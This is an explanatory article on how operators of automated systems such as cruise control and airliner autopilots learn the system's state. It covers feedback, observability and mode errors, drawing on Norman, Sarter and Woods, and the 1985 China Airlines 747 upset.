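# Feedback and observability in automated systems: how operators learn what the system is doing

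## What does an operator need to know about an automated system?

Autopilots, power-plant controllers and ships' steering systems do work that people once did by hand. A person, the operator, usually still chooses the goal, watches the result and takes over when something goes wrong. To do that well, the operator has to know what the system is doing and what it is about to do. Helmsmen who steer by hand learn much of this by steering. When an autopilot steers, they have to learn it mostly from displays, which are sometimes poor. Researchers in human factors, the study of how well people and equipment fit together, have worked on this problem for decades. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where records of what went wrong are unusually good.

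A car's cruise control is enough to illustrate the basic ideas. The driver picks a speed, presses a button and takes a foot off the accelerator, and a computer works the throttle to hold that speed.

### State, mode and feedback

A system's state is its condition at a given moment. For the car, this includes its speed, the speed the driver has stored, how far open the throttle is and how hot the brakes are. Some of these don't appear on any display, but they are still part of the state.

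A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves, including how it responds to a given input. Many cars have one button marked both "resume" and "+". While the cruise control is holding a speed, pressing this button raises that speed a little. Braking suspends the cruise control, and the same press then accelerates the car back to the speed it held before. A driver who wanted one more kilometre per hour and gets thirty has made a mode error, which is an action that would have been right in another mode.

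Adaptive cruise control, a newer version, also measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. It holds the chosen speed on an open road and keeps a gap behind a slower vehicle. While the road is clear, speed-holding is the active mode, the one controlling the car now. Gap-keeping is armed, which means it will take over when a set condition is met, in this case when a slower vehicle comes within a certain distance. This change is an uncommanded transition because the driver presses nothing to trigger it. The reverse change can be more startling. If a lorry turns off after the driver has followed it at 80 km/h for twenty minutes, the car accelerates towards its stored speed of 120 km/h, which the driver may have forgotten.

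Airliners have many modes. Sarter and Woods (1993) examined flight decks for NASA in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. On those flight decks, the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It also changed modes without a new instruction, for instance when the aircraft reached a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition.

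Feedback is information the operator gets about what the system did and what state it is now in. In a car with cruise control, the driver gets it from the speedometer, the cruise-control symbol on the dashboard, the sound of the engine and the push of the seat.

Drivers fit this information into a mental model, their beliefs about how the system works and what state it is in. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, writes that people build such models from what the system, their surroundings and their instructions make available, and argues that once the operator has given a command, only feedback can update the model. A detailed model can still be wrong. The engineer Thomas Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, distinguishes how specific a person's expectations are from how well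 they match the truth, which he calls calibration. For example, a driver may be certain that the car will brake for a stationary queue when its cruise control responds only to moving vehicles. This expectation is specific but badly calibrated, and driving on an empty road will not correct it.

### From controlling to supervising

Suppose a driver without cruise control wants to travel at 100 km/h. The speedometer reads 96, so the driver presses the pedal, looks again, sees 101 and eases off. Engineers call this a control loop. It consists of a desired state, an action that moves the system towards it, a measurement of the resulting state, and a correction if the measurement differs from the desired state. Cruise control runs the same loop with a speed sensor in place of the driver's eyes and a computer in place of the foot.

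The driver's job becomes supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automation and monitors it instead of controlling the process by hand. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, divides this work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. The driver decides that the motorway is quiet enough for cruise control, sets a speed, watches the car's speed and the traffic, brakes when a car cuts in, and perhaps learns that the system lets the car run too fast downhill. The steps repeat on different timescales. The driver makes small adjustments while monitoring, an intervention and a new instruction take longer, and the driver may not use what they have learned to change a plan until another trip.

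There are now two control loops. The computer runs a fast one, from speed sensor to throttle and back. The person runs a slower one around it, using only the information that comes out of the fast loop.

Driving by hand itself supplied some of that information. A driver pressing the pedal will almost certainly notice that the car needs more and more throttle to keep its speed. When an automated system controls the throttle, the driver loses this information unless a designer provides it another way. Norman acknowledges that manual control had serious faults, since it gave people a heavy workload and depended on their constant alertness, but says it kept them continually informed.

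Sheridan and Hennessy explain the term "supervisory" by comparing the operator with a manager. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. No supervisor can follow every event in a complex system, so the summary has to leave something out. Sheridan and Hennessy's ideal system gives the supervisor all the information a particular decision needs and no more. This is hard to achieve because the designer must determine in advance what information the decision will need, and the most important decisions may arise in situations nobody foresaw.

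Supervisory control can also have a broader meaning, in which the computer only translates commands or processes data, without closing a feedback loop of its own. An electronic accelerator pedal, for example, turns the position of the foot into a throttle opening without checking the resulting speed. Cruise control checks the speed and adjusts the throttle to maintain it. A supervisor who deals with the process entirely through a computer may be unable to tell which arrangement is at work, and so may not know whether the car will hold its speed on a hill.

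Operators also use automation differently depending on what they can find out about it. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy a system seems, however reliable it actually is. Drivers who cannot tell whether the cruise control has detected the car ahead will keep a foot over the brake, even if the system works perfectly, and eventually they will find it easier to drive themselves.

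### The questions operators ask

Earl Wiener surveyed airline pilots about cockpit automation in the 1980s. Sarter and Woods credit him with observing that pilots on highly automated flight decks most often ask three things about the automation: its present action, the reason for that action, and its next move. They add a fourth question, how the crew got into the current mode.

An operator needs to know what an automated system is doing, why, what it will do next, and how it got into its current mode. For example, a car with adaptive cruise control might slow from 120 to 80 km/h to keep a gap behind a lorry that its sensor has detected. If the lane clears, the car will accelerate to 120. The gap-keeping mode was already armed and took over when the lorry came within range. A driver with only a speedometer knows that the car is doing 80 and has to guess the rest. To answer all four questions,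 the driver needs the active mode, the condition that triggered it, the armed mode or stored target that comes next, and some record of the recent past.

"Why" can be the hardest of the four, as it was in one of the incidents that pilots described to Sarter and Woods. A crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. Later the aircraft reached the point where the display showed it should start down, but it did not descend, even though the autopilot, the automatic throttles and the vertical navigation mode were all engaged. By the time the pilots worked out that the old altitude entry was to blame, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent, and the computer made up for the delay by descending at 6,000 feet per minute. The crew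 had been able to see which modes were engaged, but not that the altitude they had entered much earlier was keeping the aircraft from descending.

Surprise of this kind seems to have been common. Sarter and Woods report that in Wiener's survey, about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent that there were modes and features they did not understand. These figures measure agreement with statements, so they don't show how serious the surprises were, and the pilots were flying 1980s equipment.

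Five years later, in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), the same two researchers published a longer list of what they had heard from pilots. Some of the additions are about control, such as how to stop the machine from doing what it is doing. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, treat this as a separate requirement called directability, meaning that people must be able to redirect the automation when they see a need to step in. For example, a driver may understand why the car is speeding up but still fumble for the button that cancels the acceleration.

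### Command, state and effort

A dashboard can show the speed the driver asked for, the speed the car has reached, or how hard the engine is working to hold that speed. These are a command, a state and an effort, and they are easy to confuse.

An operator needs to know what an automated system is doing, because a command shows only what somebody asked it to do. Many cars still display the stored cruise control speed, perhaps in grey, after the driver has braked and the cruise control has disengaged. Sarter and Woods observed a similar problem in a simulator study of twenty airline pilots. Several times, pilots entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would have acted on the new target once told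 about it.

An operator also needs to know that the displayed state is a measurement, which can differ from the true state. Sheridan uses different symbols for the commands, the measured state and the true state of a process, and notes that the true state can be known only by experiment. When a car's driven wheels spin on ice, a speedometer that measures their rotation may show 60 km/h while the car barely moves.

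Effort gets less attention than the other two. Suppose the car is towing a caravan up a hill that grows steeper, with figures something like these:

| Point on the road | Speed asked for | Speed reached | Throttle opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat road | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 30% |
| Foot of the hill | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 60% |
| Steeper | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 95% |
| Steeper still | 100 km/h | 88 km/h | 100% |

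In the first three rows, command and state match exactly, so a driver who looks only at those two numbers has no reason to expect a change. The throttle column shows the reserve running out. In Sheridan's scheme, the throttle opening is also a command, but the computer gives it to the engine inside the fast loop, where the driver does not ordinarily see it.

Norman describes an example from a report that a captain filed with NASA's incident reporting system in 1987. A three-engined aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed a puzzling drop in one fuel tank. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Until then,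 the autopilot had kept the wings level, as the crew had asked, but it had to turn the wheel further and further to do so.

### Two meanings of observability

Engineers and human-factors researchers use the word "observability" differently. Formal observability, the control-theory sense, means that a system's internal state can be worked out from its outputs and known inputs, even if doing so is difficult. Sheridan describes automatic controllers that contain a program called an observer or estimator, which uses a model of the process to do this kind of calculation. In human factors, observability is how readily an operator can understand from the available feedback what the system is doing and will do.

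A car shows how formal observability differs from observability in the human-factors sense. A driver with an odometer and a clock but no speedometer could still work out the car's speed by dividing distance by time, so the speed is formally observable. But a driver won't do that calculation in traffic, so in the human-factors sense the speed is much less observable than it was with a speedometer. A driver with only a speedometer can't work out where on the road the car is, however long they record the readings, because two cars a hundred kilometres apart could produce identical records. Redesigning the dashboard wouldn't help, because the driver would need another sensor or at least a known starting point. Formal observability therefore limits what a display can show from a given set of measurements, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will take in what is shown.

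During the fuel leak, the crew could see what the autopilot was doing because it moved the same control wheel that the pilots use, in front of all three crew members. Yet neither pilot noticed the wheel's position until the second officer spoke up about the fuel. Norman later took part in an informal re-run in a Boeing 727 simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This informal trial is weak evidence that the first crew wasn't simply careless. Norman's group concluded that the wheel's position was not very noticeable and that normal cockpit work had distracted the crew.

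Even when operators look at an indication, they may need to interpret it. An airliner's flight mode annunciator, part of the cockpit display, names the autopilot and autothrottle modes. Sarter and Woods describe such indications as raw data, which become information about the present or future only when a pilot with an adequate mental model works out what they imply. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover.

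Pilots can go long stretches of a flight without watching the annunciator, but they have to predict when a mode will change so that they can look at the right indication at the right moment. In the simulator study, only five of the twenty pilots knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, which a crew uses to abandon a landing and climb away, would be available. Operators rely on their mental model to know when and where to look for the feedback they need to correct that model when it is faulty.

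## Is feedback the only way an operator can learn a system's state?

Norman argued that accidents in high-risk industries happened because automation gave operators too little feedback. People at the time often blamed "overautomation" instead, meaning that machines had taken over too much of the work. Norman thought automation worked properly under normal conditions but didn't keep the people responsible for the whole task informed enough, so they were unprepared when conditions went beyond what it could handle. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting on human factors in high-risk situations in June 1989, and it was published the following year.

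### How the argument runs

Norman uses the term "system image" for all the information from which people build their mental model. Automation tends to reduce this information. He cites Shoshana Zuboff's study of a modern paper mill, whose operators had once walked the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. By the time of her study, they sat above the floor in an air-conditioned glass room that kept out the sound, and their meters did not give them the same information. Most of what they learned had to come from displays that somebody had chosen to build.

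He therefore stresses feedback after a command, which he calls "the only way we can update our mental models of the system". Without it, people may not know whether a device received their request, whether it is carrying out the request properly or whether a problem is developing.

He thinks designers leave out such important feedback partly through insensitivity and partly because the automation itself doesn't need it. An autopilot holds the wings level just as well whether or not the crew knows how hard it is working, so a designer whose task is to keep the wings level can complete it without giving the crew that information. The crew needs it only because equipment fails and unexpected things happen. A machine that never failed and could handle every situation wouldn't need an operator.

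If Norman is right, there should be a fairly common kind of accident in which the automation compensates for a growing problem, the flight looks normal, and the crew learns of the problem only when the automation can no longer compensate. He gives two aviation cases of this kind and one that involved no automation.

### The engine failure over the Pacific

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, that engine flamed out. The remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. The autopilot had no control over the rudder, the surface on the tail that pilots normally use to counter uneven thrust.

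The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) includes these readings from the flight recorder:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
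| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

The bank hardly changed for more than a minute while the autopilot turned the wheel to 22.9 degrees, the most it could apply. The aircraft then began to roll the other way. At about 10:14:50 the captain, worried by the falling airspeed, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, and he did not stabilize it until about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured, and large pieces of the tail broke off.

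Norman's much shorter account is more favorable to the crew. He says they were unaware of the developing problem and had too little time to find the cause once the autopilot reached its limit. The NTSB investigators found that the captain knew an engine had failed, and that the crew lost control more than three minutes after it lost thrust, which the investigators considered more than enough time to react. They concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. So the captain knew more than Norman suggests, but he did not know how much the autopilot was correcting for the failure.

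The investigators largely agree with Norman about that effort. They wrote that only the falling airspeed and the control wheel would have shown in the cockpit that the situation was worsening, and that the wheel lay outside the captain's regular instrument scan. They concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have had to make the growing corrections himself, and the NTSB thought he would probably have been more alert to them.

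The fuel leak that a captain reported in 1987 began in the same way, but that crew caught it because the second officer mentioned a fuel reading he could not explain.

### The captain who did not answer

Norman's remaining case is the crash of a small Air New England commuter aircraft on its approach to Hyannis, on Cape Cod, in June 1979. The captain, who was flying, died in the crash. His first officer later testified that he had made all the required callouts except one, and that the captain had acknowledged none of them. He had also remarked that the aircraft was too low. The first officer did not find the silence odd, because the captain was also the president of the airline, had just hired him, hardly ever answered callouts and often flew low.

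Norman writes that the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead from a heart attack. The official finding, reproduced in the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, is more cautious. The investigators could not conclusively determine why the crew failed to react, but they believed the captain's "degraded physiological condition" had seriously impaired him. They also cited poor crew coordination.

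This case matters to Norman because it involved no automation. In the other two, an autopilot was flying and the crew was also getting little useful feedback, so either could be blamed. At Hyannis, a person was controlling the aircraft, he apparently stopped functioning properly, and his colleague did not find out. Norman concludes that a lack of continual feedback and interaction caused the problem in all three cases.

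A calculation with invented figures shows how little the first officer could learn from the captain's silence. Suppose a healthy captain answers nine callouts in ten, independently of one another. The probability that he ignores three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. An unconscious captain is certain to ignore them, so three silences are strong evidence that something is wrong. But if a healthy captain answers only one callout in twenty, he will ignore three in a row about 86 percent of the time, and three silences are almost no evidence of a problem. Crews have a similar difficulty with an autopilot that doesn't indicate how hard it is working, because it is just as silent when it is about to reach its limit as it is on a normal flight.

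Even with more talkative captains, crews can be slow to notice that the captain is incapacitated. Norman quotes the investigators' summary of a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

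The United study also found that first officers were reluctant to take control from a captain. That complicates Norman's reading of Hyannis, because a first officer who had realized what was happening might still have hesitated to act. The crash shows that a crew can lose track of whoever is flying even without automation, but it doesn't rule out that automation contributed to the 747 upset. Norman seems to accept this, since he grants that many current problems result from automation that people have designed and applied badly.

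### An autopilot and a talking first officer

Norman isolates what the autopilot lacks by imagining two captains, one who hands control to an autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. From the captain's point of view, the job is automated in both cases. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates and the captain notices only by chance. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman thinks such a remark would almost certainly have led the crew to find the failing engine or the fuel leak much earlier.

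The second officer's puzzled comment about the fuel gauge is real evidence for this. Norman also cites Edwin Hutchins's work on ship navigation teams, whose constant talk keeps members informed and helps them catch errors. But the comparison is imaginary. When Norman wrote the paper, he was planning a formal experiment on it and had taken part only in the informal simulator re-run of the fuel leak.

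The two imagined pilots differ in the controls they can use as well as in their willingness to talk. A first officer flying the 747 by hand could have used the rudder, which the autopilot could not, and might have prevented the upset without speaking. According to the NTSB, the real first officer did tell the captain that the airspeed was falling and later that the aircraft was banking to the right. But he was not flying, so he had not felt the wheel moving, and by the time he mentioned the bank the captain was already disconnecting the autopilot. Norman's imagined first officer knows what to report because his hands are on the controls, and it is hard to tell from these cases how much of the benefit comes from the talking.

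### How a correction can hide a disturbance

Control theory can explain why a flight may look normal while the autopilot is making larger and larger corrections. Rudolf Kalman introduced the formal concept of observability around 1960. A system is observable if two different starting states can never produce the same record of outputs from the same known inputs.

The following example is a simplified illustration and not a model of any real aircraft. Let r be the rate at which the aircraft is turning, d a constant disturbance such as the lopsided push after an engine failure, and u the correction that a pilot or autopilot applies. A prime marks the value at the next time step:

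r' = 0.5r + d + u

d' = d

At each step, half of the existing turn dies away, and the disturbance and the correction are added to what remains. The crew wants to know d, but the only instrument shows r.

If the autopilot sets u = −d, the disturbance and the correction cancel, leaving r' = 0.5r. A pilot flying by hand knows u and can rearrange the first equation to get d = r' − 0.5r − u. The table shows the instrument's readings from a starting turn rate of 4, first with the autopilot on and then with a pilot who has not yet applied any correction (u = 0).

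| Time step | Autopilot, d = 0 | Autopilot, d = 3 | By hand, d = 0 | By hand, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.75 |

With the autopilot on, the readings are the same whether or not there is a disturbance. When the pilot flies by hand, one step is enough to work out the disturbance, d. The pilot expected a reading of 2 and sees 5, so can conclude that d is 3.

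Engineers can use an observability matrix to check this without trying out numbers. In this example, the top row shows how the present reading depends on r and d, and the bottom row shows how the next reading depends on them. The rank of the matrix is the number of rows that give independent information, and it must be 2 to determine both unknowns. The present reading is r, so the top row is (1, 0). Under manual control, the next reading is 0.5r + d, plus a known correction that the pilot can subtract, so the bottom row is (0.5, 1) and the rank is 2. With the autopilot on, the bottom row is (0.5, 0), which is half the top row, so the rank is 1. Later readings add only smaller multiples of the same row, so the crew cannot work out d however long they watch.

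The pilot can also learn the disturbance d from a display of u, without taking back control of the aircraft. Since the autopilot sets u = −d, a reading of −3 means that d is 3.

Real autopilots don't know the disturbance in advance. They respond to the small errors it causes, so the instruments usually show some trace of it, such as the two or three degrees of bank in the 747. The correction they can make is also limited. Suppose the autopilot in the example can correct by at most 5 and the disturbance is 7. The remaining 2 acts on the turn rate, which climbs from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. The crew can now see that something is wrong, but the autopilot cannot correct any further. The 747's flight recorder shows a similar pattern, with the bank reversing only after the wheel reached its limit.

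Operators can sometimes uncover a hidden disturbance by removing the correction, as the fuel-leak crew did when they disconnected the autopilot.

### What else can inform an operator?

The crews of the 747 and the leaking aircraft did have a display of u, because they could have seen the control wheel turn. Norman admits this and makes the same point about Hyannis, where the first officer's instruments showed a steep, fast descent. He writes that the problems in all three cases were not due to a lack of information, "at least not in the technical sense". No person or device drew attention to the information that was available.

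This admission makes it harder to say what Norman means by feedback. If he means a signal that an attentive person could have read, the crews had it, and "lack of feedback" is the wrong diagnosis. If he means information that people take in, the crews lacked it, but the claim that feedback is the only way to update a mental model becomes almost trivial, because only information that reaches people can change their beliefs.

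The claim is more interesting if feedback means any evidence of what the system is doing now, whether from a display, a colleague or the view out of the window. The question is then what an operator could learn without such evidence.

An operator may also be able to infer a system's state from training. The 747 captain had never had an engine fail in flight, but he had practised this on 11 simulator flights. According to the NTSB, Boeing's training manual told pilots to add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly central, and then disengage the autopilot to finish trimming by hand. A captain who remembered this could have worked out, without looking at the wheel, that the autopilot was holding it well over to the left. But he would first have needed to know that the engine had failed, and he learned that from the engine gauges and the flight engineer.

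Written instructions and records have the same limitation. The aircraft's logbook showed that the same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days. The crew might have watched that engine more closely after reading those entries, but they could not have learned from them that the engine was failing again that morning.

Operators predict from what they already believe. In the worked example, a pilot who sees a turn rate of 4 and believes there is no disturbance will predict 2, 1 and 0.5, even if a disturbance of 3 has since appeared. The prediction becomes useful when the instrument reads 5 and the pilot notices the difference. An operator with no expectation might see nothing wrong with a reading of 5. Prediction therefore helps people recognize an unexpected change, but only when they have an observation to compare with the prediction.

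Operators can sometimes learn a system's state by perceiving it directly. The second officer in the fuel-leak incident looked through a cabin window and saw fuel swirling along the wing. The 747 captain began to regain control when his aircraft came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. The automation did not supply the information in either case. Norman's "only" is therefore too strong if feedback means what an automated system reports about itself. It is much more plausible if feedback includes everything people can observe of the system and its effects, at least for unexpected changes. For foreseeable changes, such as scheduled ones, training and prediction may be enough.

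People can also look at feedback without updating their model of the system. While the 747 was diving through cloud, the attitude indicators, which show an aircraft's pitch and bank, rotated so far that both pilots thought the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and concluded that the crew had probably become disoriented and could not believe what the instruments showed. The flight engineer saw low readings on the three good engines, moved their throttles, got no visible response and wrongly decided that those engines had flamed out too. The investigators believed that the engines were only idling, and an idling engine speeds up slowly at high altitude. The aircraft still had electrical power from its engine-driven generators, which should have made him doubt his conclusion. Both the pilots and the engineer had feedback, but they needed a better model of the system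 to interpret it.

### Less intelligent or more?

Norman proposes that designers make automation either less intelligent or more so. In his view, the autopilots of 1989 fell awkwardly in between. They could take over work from people, but could not handle every abnormality or comment on their own work as a colleague would.

The 747 case gives some support for using less automation, because the NTSB thought that hands-on flying would probably have made the captain more alert to the problem. This is a reason to disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure, as the captain's training recommended, but not to fly across the Pacific by hand. Norman credits automation with reducing workload and thinks it has probably helped to lower accident rates. The Hyannis case, which he uses to show that automation isn't the culprit, also counts against this half of his remedy. It shows that a crew can be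 badly informed without any automation, so removing automation does not by itself restore feedback.

For Norman, more intelligent automation would monitor its own monitoring. It would detect that it was compensating more than usual, or that the fuel level in one tank was falling when only another tank should be supplying the engines, and would tell the crew as a colleague would. He concedes that any competent computer scientist could write a program for those particular problems. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would recognize the next problem, in some other part of the aircraft, and report it without irritating the crew. Alarms that each went off at a single fixed threshold were already causing trouble because there were so many and they were unreliable.

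Norman's two autopilot cases support a more modest proposal, a warning based on the position of the control wheel, which moved steadily away from the centre in both. Such a warning would have required no general intelligence. On the 747, a warning set at 15 degrees of wheel movement would have come more than a minute and a half before the captain disconnected the autopilot. He might not have responded, since he had stopped looking at an attitude indicator right next to the airspeed indicator he was watching. Norman argues that general intelligence is needed for problems designers have not foreseen, which is reasonable, but these incidents do not test that argument. For Hyannis, he suggests that the two pilots should have worked as equals and followed the normal callout procedures.

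Twenty-five years later, in *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk about self-driving cars, Norman (2014) put more weight on the limits of human attention, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had discussed in 1983. He described automation as most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because people come to trust it and their minds wander. Drivers also have much less time to recover than airline pilots. They may have one or two seconds, during which a car at 60 miles per hour travels roughly 90 to 180 feet, and good feedback may be of little use to a driver who starts paying attention only then.

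Norman therefore wanted drivers to stay involved by making high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car handled the precise steering and braking. He also wanted the automation to tell the driver when it was compensating for road conditions or other traffic, and above all when it was nearing the limits of its ability. The 747 accident supports this last request more directly than it supports his earlier call for greater intelligence, because the autopilot's limit was a fixed 22.9 degrees and the wheel took more than two minutes to reach it.

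## How do operators lose track of the mode?

In Norman's two autopilot cases, the crews didn't notice how much the autopilot was compensating. Operators can also make the more basic mistake of misidentifying the system's mode. They may then expect the wrong response from every control the mode affects.

### From word processors to autopilots

Early research on mode errors mostly concerned simple programs such as word processors. Many word processors have an insert mode, in which new letters push the old ones along, and an overtype mode, in which new letters replace them. A typist who adds a word to the middle of a sentence, wrongly thinking the program is in insert mode, may erase the words that follow. The damage shows on the screen at once and stops when the typist stops. If the typist is wrong about the mode but doesn't type, the text doesn't change.

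Sarter and Woods call the typist's mistake an error of commission, because the user has to do something for harm to follow. An autopilot can keep acting and change mode while the pilot does nothing. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can therefore make an error of omission by failing to intervene.

A Boeing 737 captain described such an error to NASA's incident reporting system in December 2007 (quoted in *Autoflight Audit*, Rosenkrans, 2008). The aircraft was turning to a heading of 325 degrees in heading select mode, which should have ended the turn there. About 25 degrees short, it flew through the wake of another aircraft and the mode changed to control wheel steering, which did not stop the turn. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control gave them a corrected heading, and the aircraft strayed about 70 degrees off course. The captain's account does not suggest that either pilot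 pressed a wrong button.

Designers often have good reasons for building in uncommanded mode changes. If a 737-300 pilot asks for an excessive rate of climb in vertical speed mode, the system changes to another climb mode that keeps the airspeed safe. Victor Riley, a human-factors consultant, described a riskier example in Aviation Today in 2005. Some aircraft, on losing the radio signal that guides them down to the runway, change from approach mode to vertical speed mode and keep descending at the same rate. This puts them in the right position if the signal returns. If it doesn't, and the crew has missed the change, the aircraft may keep descending until it hits the ground.

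Pilots can also trigger a transition without meaning to. Sarter and Woods list three ways to start "open descent" on an Airbus A320, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft holds its speed by lowering its nose. The pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while another mode, "expedite", is active. Open descent also starts if the pilot selects a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target. A pilot who doesn't realize the aircraft is that close may think he has changed only the target altitude. Sarter and Woods believe this happened before a crash at Bangalore in 1990. Rosenkrans describes another pilot who accidentally switched off altitude hold while cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe. The aircraft climbed slowly until an altitude alert sounded.

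An armed mode can also fail to take over when the crew expects it to. Riley suggests this as one possible reason a Korean Air Lines 747 strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983.

These mistakes are harder to catch than a typist's. A wrong entry in a flight management system may have no visible effect for a long time, and the other pilot can change the settings in the meantime. Sarter and Woods point out that two experienced people with different habits may find it especially hard to keep track of what each has entered.

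### Three sources of confusion

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) traces mode problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what the next transition will do.

Displays can make it easy to mistake one mode for another. In one type of airliner, pilots use the same window to enter a vertical speed, in feet per minute, or a flight path angle, in degrees. Sarter and Woods note that an entry of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a descent at 2.5 degrees loses about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who intended that angle but commanded 2,500 feet per minute would descend nearly four times as fast as intended. This kind of confusion played a part in an A320 crash in France in 1992.

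Pilots who identify the mode correctly may still misunderstand it. An autopilot can control airspeed by changing the engines' thrust, by raising or lowering the nose, or by doing both. The method depends on the overall automation mode, according to a researcher quoted in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000). Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode took its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

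A design problem on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 led pilots to misunderstand its modes and fail to predict what the aircraft would do. In flight level change mode, the aircraft levelled off at the altitude the pilot had selected. In vertical speed mode, it kept climbing or descending at a constant rate. According to Riley, pilots who wanted a gentler level-off would adjust the rate as they neared their altitude. This switched the aircraft to vertical speed mode and removed the altitude target, and some aircraft flew through their assigned altitudes. Pilots saw no reason why changing the rate should remove the target, but the engineers had reasoned that a mode for holding a rate did not need one.

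Mode changes become harder to predict as the number of transition rules grows. Each rule states when one mode changes to another. For example, a climb mode changes to altitude capture when the aircraft comes within a certain distance of its target altitude. Riley reports in Aviation Today that researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules for transitions between the vertical modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them.

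Degani and colleagues describe the status of a complex system as a list of the active modes in all its components. One airliner that Aviation Today described in 2000 had 11 modes for automatic thrust, 17 for the vertical flight path and 10 for the lateral path, plus three combined modes. Choosing one from each of the three main groups gives 11 × 17 × 10 = 1,870 combinations. Many of these probably never occur, but no pilot could learn the system by practising every combination.

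A system can have many rules without confusing its operators. Drivers can easily use an automatic gearbox without knowing when it changes gear, because the accelerator does much the same thing in every gear. On the MD-11, though, the same researchers found that many modes had similar labels on the display but could produce very different flight paths. Pilots therefore needed to know at least some of the rules, and the training material left some out.

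### What pilots knew in the simulator

Sarter and Woods tested this kind of knowledge in their simulator study of twenty airline pilots. Fourteen had experience on the Boeing 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were about to finish their training on it. Each pilot flew for about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer, while an instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers introduced problems and asked questions, mostly when the pilot wasn't busy.

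The researchers chose many of these problems because earlier reports and observations suggested that pilots would find them difficult, so the failure rates don't show how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights. Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the throttle levers towards takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again. At 64 knots the autothrottle stops moving the levers, and the pilot can set them by hand.

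Sixteen of the twenty said they would pull back the throttles, use reverse thrust and brake, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about this step directly, three of the sixteen realized they had missed it. The other four had included it from the start, although one thought it was standard procedure and couldn't explain why it mattered.

Three pilots could describe how the autothrottle worked during takeoff but didn't apply this knowledge when asked to plan an aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge". Thirteen others didn't understand how the autothrottle worked during takeoff. An extra lecture might have helped them, but the first three already had the facts and needed practice using them. This is why Sarter and Woods recommend teaching pilots about automation in the situations where they will need the knowledge.

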